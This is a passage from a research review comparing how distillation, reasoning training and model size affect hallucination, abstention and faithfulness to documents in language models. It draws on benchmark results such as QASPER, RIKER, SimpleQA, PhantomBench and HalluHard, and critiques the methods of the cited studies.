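where S is the student's probability and the T values are the teachers'. Suppose the student gives the first token of an abstention a probability of 0.4, the strong teacher 0.7 and the weak teacher 0.1. The tanh term is then 0.96, so training pushes the token up. If the teachers' probabilities were the other way round, the term would be −0.96 and training would push it down.

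The Qwen student has 1.7 billion parameters and its strong teacher has 4 billion. The Llama student has 3 billion and its strong teacher has 8 billion. An exact match is an answer identical to a reference answer.

| | Qwen, correct abstention | Qwen, exact match | Llama, correct abstention | Llama, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.7% | 60.1% | 46.2% | 54.2% |
| Reverse KL | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
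| Forward KL | 69.9% | 71.4% | 68.2% | 65.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 68.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Contrastive method | **71.6%** | **72.1%** | **73.0%** | **69.0%** |
| Strong teacher | 62.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 67.1% |

Both contrastive students abstained correctly more often than their strong teachers, but most of the improvement did not depend on the weak teacher. Forward KL alone raised the Qwen student's score from 55.7% to 69.9%, well above its teacher's, and the contrast added less than 2 points.

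The choice of training questions probably helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher. The researchers used reference answers to select only questions that the strong teacher answered correctly at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never did. Unanswerable questions made up 27% of the resulting set for Qwen and 50% for Llama.

Neither student seems to have improved its score by refusing every question. If a correct abstention counts as an exact match, as is usual for SQuAD 2.0, the figures imply that exact match on answerable questions rose from about 65% to 73% for the Qwen student and from about 62% to 65% for the Llama student. Both students still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

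The Llama student trained with one rival method scored only 2% on correct abstention under the automatic check, partly because it had learned to begin its reasoning with a malformed tag. Ignoring the tag raised the score to 13%, still far below the untrained student's.

### Right answers that do not depend on the document

A student model may give the answer in a document because it used the document, or because it would have given that answer without it. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by editing the documents. They took questions about scientific papers from the QASPER dataset, changed the one fact that determined each answer, and updated every passage that depended on it. For example, if the edited paper named a different dataset, a faithful student would change its answer.

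The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained in several ways, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. "Kept old answer" is the share of originally correct answers that the student repeated after the document was edited. "Abstained" is how often the student declined to answer after the necessary evidence was deleted from the document.

| Training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Kept old answer | Abstained | Claims supported |
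|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | **44.5%** | **20.1%** | **22.0%** | **69.8%** |
| SFT on answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | **52.4%** | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |

Every step that improved accuracy on the original documents made the student less faithful by all four other measures. After on-policy distillation, the student still gave an outdated answer on about 19% of questions, up from 10%. The pattern held on a second dataset, PeerQA, where accuracy rose 2.1 points on original documents and fell 2.6 points on edited ones.

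The third row is the most direct evidence that reasoning distillation can harm faithfulness. Filtering out reasoning that ended in a wrong answer did not prevent the harm.

The student's existing preferences seem to account for much of this effect. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favoured each original answer without seeing the document. In the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, on-policy distillation raised the student's rate of keeping the original answer by about 5 percentage points. In the quarter where it was strongest, the increase was about 20 points.

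Changing the training signal made a large difference:

| Change to on-policy distillation | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Kept old answer | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reverse KL) | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Forward KL | 50.7% | 43.1% | 28.8% | 63.2% |
| Forward KL, temperature 2 | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% | 66.4% |
| Teacher sees which passage holds the answer | **60.6%** | **52.6%** | **14.8%** | **76.0%** |
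| Each question paired with two documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

Pointing the teacher to the decisive passage worked best, but someone must mark that passage in every training document. The paper's own method, in the last row, trains the student on two versions of a document that support different answers. It recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited documents, though some of that gain may come from practice, because the training pairs resemble the test. The rate of abstention after the evidence was deleted also recovered, from 14.4% to 19.1%, which suggests that the student learned something broader.

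Studies that measure only accuracy miss this drawback. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter student, trained on the reasoning of a 671-billion-parameter teacher, could match a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training at predicting conditions from retrieved documents. This gain is consistent with the QASPER results, where reasoning distillation also raised accuracy on unedited documents.

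A reasoning teacher can itself be relatively faithful to a supplied document. Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1, a common source of reasoning for students, hallucinated more than the earlier DeepSeek-V3. But the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), using a different automatic judge, lists a hallucination rate of 9.8% for a later version of R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

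### Comparison with the results on factuality

Tang and Yang found that forward KL taught missing facts far better than reverse KL, and on QASPER forward KL also kept the student more responsive to the document. Both results could arise because reverse KL only weakly raises the probability of tokens the student considers unlikely, and a student that strongly prefers its remembered answer gives the document's answer a low probability. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

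Training a model on text it wrote itself worked for the television manual but did not help in Becker and colleagues' test of biographies written from memory. In the manual study, the student could draw its answers from the supplied text and GPT-4o corrected them, two safeguards that a base model writing from memory lacks.

Better-informed teachers also had opposite effects in two experiments. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, training a model to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents greatly increased its false claims. On QASPER, giving the teacher extra information made the student more faithful, probably because the student was given the same document and the extra information only identified the relevant parts of it.

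In the document experiments, on-policy distillation raised abstention on SQuAD 2.0 but lowered it on QASPER. The SQuAD training sets contained many unanswerable questions, while standard training on QASPER paired each question with a document that supported an answer. Shi and colleagues saw a similar decline in refusals when they used reinforcement learning only on solvable mathematics problems. The SQuAD and QASPER studies also differ in other ways, including document length and whether the student had already been post-trained.

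Distillation looks better in the summarisation results than in those on QASPER, perhaps because news articles seldom contradict what a student model learned in training. Tests that create such a contradiction are harder, and the student models in Goyal et al. also did worse on them after distilled pretraining.

### Small released models

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test that needs neither human annotation nor a model as judge. A program generates a database of fictional people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the documents are generated from the database, every correct answer is known in advance.

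Grounding is accuracy on questions that a single document answers. Fabrication is the error rate on trick questions, such as one about a person who appears nowhere in the documents or about the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The figures below come from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which used about 32,000 tokens of documents and reported each model's results at the temperature where it was most accurate overall.

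| Model | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, 2507 version | 88.2% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | **90.9%** | **21.3%** |

Larger models in a family generally found more of the facts, but size did not reliably predict how often a model fabricated. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers more often than the 1B model. One version of Qwen3 4B fabricated more than twice as often as the other, and because the two are the same size, differences in training must account for most of that gap. Roig likewise concludes that model family predicts fabrication better than size.

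The 1B model's fabrication rate can be misleading, because a model that fails to find most facts can still get the trick questions right by replying "unknown". With 128,000 tokens of documents, its fabrication rate fell to 28%, but its overall accuracy was only 29%. Over the same range, the 3B model's fabrication rate rose from 42% to 57%.

Llama 3.2 1B is the clearest case of a distilled model in the table. Nguyen and colleagues note that its pretraining used soft labels from Llama 3.1 70B and that the effect on hallucination is undocumented. According to *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Alibaba used on-policy distillation in Qwen3's post-training. RIKER includes no undistilled version of either model, so its scores don't isolate the effect of distillation.

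The 2025 edition of the test is less reliable for comparisons at this length because it had only about 11 trick questions. Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 41% of them, but to 7% of the trick questions in the larger 2026 edition.

Vectara's FaithJudge results include few small models, but they show that a smaller model is not necessarily less faithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated 6.3% of the time and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7%, while Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, hallucinated 17.0% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B 20.7%. Nguyen and colleagues list Gemini among the model families that used distillation in pretraining, but do not say which versions did. The gap between the two Gemini models is too small to mean much, particularly as Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), acknowledges that detection models and language-model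 judges do not yet identify hallucinations reliably.

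## Comparisons of released models

Anyone can test what a released model answers from memory, but usually only its developer can tell which stage of training is responsible for those answers, because two released models tend to differ in size, data and post-training all at once. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is comparing a reasoning model with the model its developers started from.

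### Reasoning models and their starting points

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 12 reasoning models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They asked each model and its counterpart every SimpleQA question and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, without providing documents, and used Qwen3-32B to grade the answers. They grouped the models by how developers had added long reasoning: SFT followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT alone, which usually means reasoning distillation. The "R1-Distill" models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

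| Training | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA, % correct | TriviaQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
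| RL only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | **63.2 → 47.2** |
| SFT only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
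| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests. All five SFT-only models declined on the average of the two tests, with losses ranging from 0.4 points for Qwen3-14B to 9.6 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In four of the five, SimpleQA fell by a larger proportion than TriviaQA, which suggests that accuracy fell most on obscure facts. The smaller of the two Llama students lost more than the larger one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

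### Loops and mismatched answers

Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the reasoning behind wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model rephrases the same faulty thought until it runs out of space. Asked what Daemon Targaryen tells Rhaenyra about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated variants of one false quotation and never answered. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned its way to Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

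Qwen3-32B again acted as judge. The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that had each fault.

| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT and RL) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | **17.8%** | 14.7% | **4.6%** | **4.3%** |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (SFT only) | 9.7% | **17.9%** | 1.0% | 1.7% |

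The distilled model got stuck in loops more often than GLM-4-Z1-32B but rarely contradicted its own reasoning. It is much smaller, so the difference may not come from the training method.

These faults explain only part of the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and the two faults appeared in at most 19% of those, or about 12% of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of them correctly, 8 of the 20 lost points would remain unexplained. A loop that ends without an answer is a failure, but it gives the user no false information.

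### Calibration and the probe

To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which groups questions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (questions in group / all questions) · |accuracy − confidence|

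| Reasoning model | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT and RL) | 0.146 | **0.120** |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT only) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B (SFT only) | 0.110 | 0.183 |

The change for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is small, and sampling settings may account for some of it. Yao and colleagues ran the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 and the R1-Distill models at 0.6, and used a different cut-off for unlikely tokens in each group. Both settings affect how often ten replies agree.

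Yao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at the end of the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. If a probe succeeds, the model still carries information about its own uncertainty, even if its answers don't reflect that uncertainty. They report that the probe's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and they conclude that these models had partly lost that information.

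Those probe scores can't support the conclusion that reasoning distillation erases a model's internal signal of whether its answers are correct, so the question is still open. Nine of the ten scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a mistake in the table. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicted "wrong" would have been right 84.5% of the time.

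Forgetting does not appear to be proportional to how much post-training changes a model's weights. The average weight changed nearly 300 times as much in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B became more accurate, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

### Lower accuracy is not a hallucination rate

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination. Their grader could mark a reply as "not attempted", but their results combine those replies with wrong answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 16 fewer of every 100 TriviaQA questions correctly than its base model, and the paper doesn't show how much of that drop came from false answers, abstentions or endless loops.

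Both sides of the comparison received the same three example questions and answers, but such examples may still make a base model less likely to abstain than a chat model.

The choice of comparison model matters more. All five SFT-only models are compared with a model labelled as a base, but only one of the four SFT-and-RL models is. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with the post-trained DeepSeek-V3 because running V3's base version was too expensive. GLM-4-9B, another comparison model, is also post-trained. Qwen3-32B is compared across two modes of the same weights, which measures the effect of thinking before answering, not training. He et al. found that OLMo 2 1B's factual recall declined during post-training, so a post-trained comparison model may be easier to beat.

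The remaining model, GLM-4-Z1-32B, gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on SimpleQA, though the SimpleQA gain is within the margin of error. It is only one model, and it comes from a different family than any of the distilled ones. To show that reinforcement learning repairs the damage from SFT, a developer would have to test the same model after each stage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for data or training schedules because they tested only released models.

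Qwen3-14B's SFT-only label is also doubtful, since the label would be wrong if the model went through Alibaba's reported on-policy distillation stage. Excluding the model doesn't change the accuracy result, because its accuracy dropped the least of the five. Excluding it weakens the calibration result, which would then depend on the small change in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

### Distilled reasoning models and invented subjects

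Questions about invented subjects test more directly whether these distilled models make things up. On PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B what invented terms meant, and it supplied a meaning 67% of the time, compared with 14% for Qwen3-32B and 11% for Qwen2.5 7B. The 67% figure covers only replies in which the model finished reasoning, so replies stuck in loops did not inflate it.

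The results for code are similar. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a JavaScript package that does not exist. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B went along with 68% of them and refused 14%. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a code-specialised relative of the same size, went along with 37% and refused 48%. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to 91 similar tasks that did have a solution, so their refusals of the impossible requests were not due to general caution.

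R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored only about 1 point lower on TriviaQA than its base model. Distillation seems to have removed little of its knowledge of common facts, yet it readily describes things that do not exist. But DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5's base model, while the Qwen models in these comparisons had been through Alibaba's post-training. The difference in hallucination may therefore come from assistant training that the student never received, rather than from imitating DeepSeek-R1. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of the same base on ordinary assistant answers and another on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then ask both about invented subjects.

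### Accuracy and guessing in models of different sizes

On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The net score depends on both. If A is the percentage of correct answers and H is the hallucination rate as a fraction,

net score = A − H · (100 − A)

In the original results, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had an accuracy of 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, for a net score of about −6.

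The trade-off is steepest for models that know little, because almost every question gives them a chance to guess. The models below are invented.

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | −71 |
| 20% | 90% | −52 |
| 10% | 60% | **−44** |

Doubling this small model's knowledge raises its score by 19 points, while reducing its hallucination rate from 90% to 60% raises it by 27. Distillation experiments that report only correct answers do not measure the larger improvement.

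How much a model knows and how readily it guesses vary just as independently among frontier models. In the October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of around 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

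### How Nvidia made Nemotron Nano 9B V2

Jackson and colleagues single out Nemotron Nano 9B V2 for a higher net score than models of similar or larger size. Unlike most small models, it has a well-documented history of distillation. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2 (2025)* describes the main steps:

1. Nvidia pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, including synthetic text from Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi-4 models.
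2. It fine-tuned this model on about 80 billion tokens of prompts and responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote many of the responses on mathematics, code and science, and Qwen3-235B wrote most of the conversational ones. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
3. It removed 6 of the 62 layers and distilled the result on about 60 billion tokens.
4. It narrowed the remaining layers, which brought the model to 8.9 billion parameters, and distilled again on about 76 billion tokens.
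5. It applied DPO and reinforcement learning, distilled briefly to recover lost performance, trained the model on human preferences, and averaged the weights from before and after that last stage.

Nvidia wanted to fit long documents into the memory of a single graphics card. For distillation, it used only forward KL, the direction that worked far better for teaching missing facts in Tang and Yang's experiments. The distillation text was about 70% post-training data and 30% pretraining data.

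None of this training obviously explains the model's reluctance to guess. The preference and reinforcement learning stages targeted tool use, instruction-following and general helpfulness, and Nvidia describes no training on admitting ignorance of facts. The fine-tuning data included prompts from When2Call, a dataset about when to call a software tool and when not to, which might have taught the model some restraint. The abstention could also come from the teachers' answers, or the model could know more than its peers after 20 trillion tokens of pretraining.

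Nvidia also made a 9-billion-parameter base model by pruning the original 12-billion-parameter base and distilling it on pretraining text. MMLU fell from 78.2% to 74.5%, while GSM8K, the school mathematics test, barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.4%. This suggests that pruning reduces knowledge more than skill, although neither test measures open factual recall well. Since Nvidia released both base models, other researchers could measure the loss of factual recall directly with TriviaQA or SimpleQA.

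### Why tests disagree about size

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, reach a simpler conclusion about size, that more capable models hallucinate less. They ask open-ended questions and, except in coding, check each factual claim against the source the model cites. The table shows hallucination rates without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
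|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 77.3% | 63.5% | 52.8% | 67.1% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| Research | 96.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Medical | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Coding | 71.0% | 54.7% | 50.3% | 62.5% | 37.2% | 25.7% |
| Average | 85.1% | 75.9% | **71.8%** | 79.5% | 65.6% | **60.0%** |

The improvement in the GPT-5 family comes mostly from law and coding. On research and medical questions, even the full GPT-5 made unsupported claims more than 90% of the time.

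Part of the disagreement with AA-Omniscience is arithmetic. Except in coding, HalluHard's rate is a share of all the claims it checks, so each additional true claim lowers it. AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Suppose two models each guess wrongly on 70% of the questions they can't answer correctly, and decline the rest:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 50% |
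| Wrong | 56% | **35%** |
| Declined | 24% | 15% |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 74% | **41%** |

The large model gives users false information much less often, but it is no better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

The benefit of a larger model also depends on whether the question is about something real or invented. A larger model is more likely to have learned the answer to a question about something real, but its extra facts help with an invented subject only if the model can detect that the subject is missing from them. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ravichander and colleagues that found the same pattern, with larger models generally hallucinating less when the task was to answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse.

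KGHaluBench uses questions about real subjects, and model size made a large difference to the results. Robertson and colleagues report that the share of attempted answers that barely resembled the subject's description averaged 55% for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 12% for the larger proprietary models. However, abstention can hide or exaggerate the effect of size. Llama 3.1 8B gave such answers to 30% of all questions and the newer Llama 3.3 70B to 25%, a modest improvement for a model nearly nine times the size. The 70B model had learned about far more subjects, but it declined only 6% of the questions, compared with 31% for the 8B model.

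PhantomBench consists of questions about invented subjects, on which the larger models sometimes did worse. These results are averages over Jung and Gonen's eight combinations of question type and subject type.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% |
| Qwen3 14B | **7%** |
| Qwen3 32B | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | **8%** |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% |

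### The gpt-oss pair

Comparing OpenAI's two gpt-oss models can support either conclusion. Dasu and colleagues call this the cleanest comparison in their study, since OpenAI trained both models in the same way and size is the main difference between them.

| | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Went along with impossible requests, overall | 46% | 46% |
| Plausible but invented packages and features | 79% | 80% |
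| Impossible algorithms and contradictory demands | 30% | **26%** |
| KGHaluBench: declined to answer | 56% | 39% |
| KGHaluBench: wrong subject, share of attempted answers | 50% | **23%** |
| KGHaluBench: wrong subject, share of all questions | 22% | **14%** |

The larger model declined less often on real subjects and was still wrong less often, so it had probably learned more about them. It had no advantage on invented packages. Nothing in a correctly spelled package name shows that it is fake, so the model would have to notice that it has never seen the name. The request is also worded as if the package were real, and such wording made models in Jung and Gonen's tests much more likely to make things up.

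Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger one has 117 billion parameters in total and the smaller 21 billion, but they use 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion per token. Comparing them is therefore a good test of adding storage but a weak test of adding computation.

The same study found a different result for Qwen2.5-Coder, which complied with 69% of the impossible requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion.

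### What changes along with size

Across all 17 models, Dasu and colleagues found that larger ones did better, particularly on mathematical impossibilities.

| Model size | Impossible algorithms and demands | Invented packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | **32%** | **61%** |

But the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the trend does not separate the effect of size from that of two years of changes in training. Newer mid-sized models do well. Google's Gemma 4 31B and IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, both from 2026, went along with 29% and 40% of all the impossible requests, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters.

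Models in the same family can also be trained differently. Yao and colleagues describe the Qwen3 reasoning models below 32 billion parameters as distilled, and Qwen3-32B as trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. Hallucination on PhantomBench jumps between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, where the training method changes. Distillation may have left the smaller models more likely to abstain than the larger one, or reinforcement learning may have made the larger one more likely to guess, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Neither explanation accounts for the similar rise in Llama 3, and the two Qwen3 models had almost equal hallucination rates when Roig tested them with supplied documents.

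OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for the closed GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models in HalluHard, or disclosed whether the smaller models were distilled from the larger ones. GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be distilled, but their high hallucination rates don't show how distillation affects hallucination.
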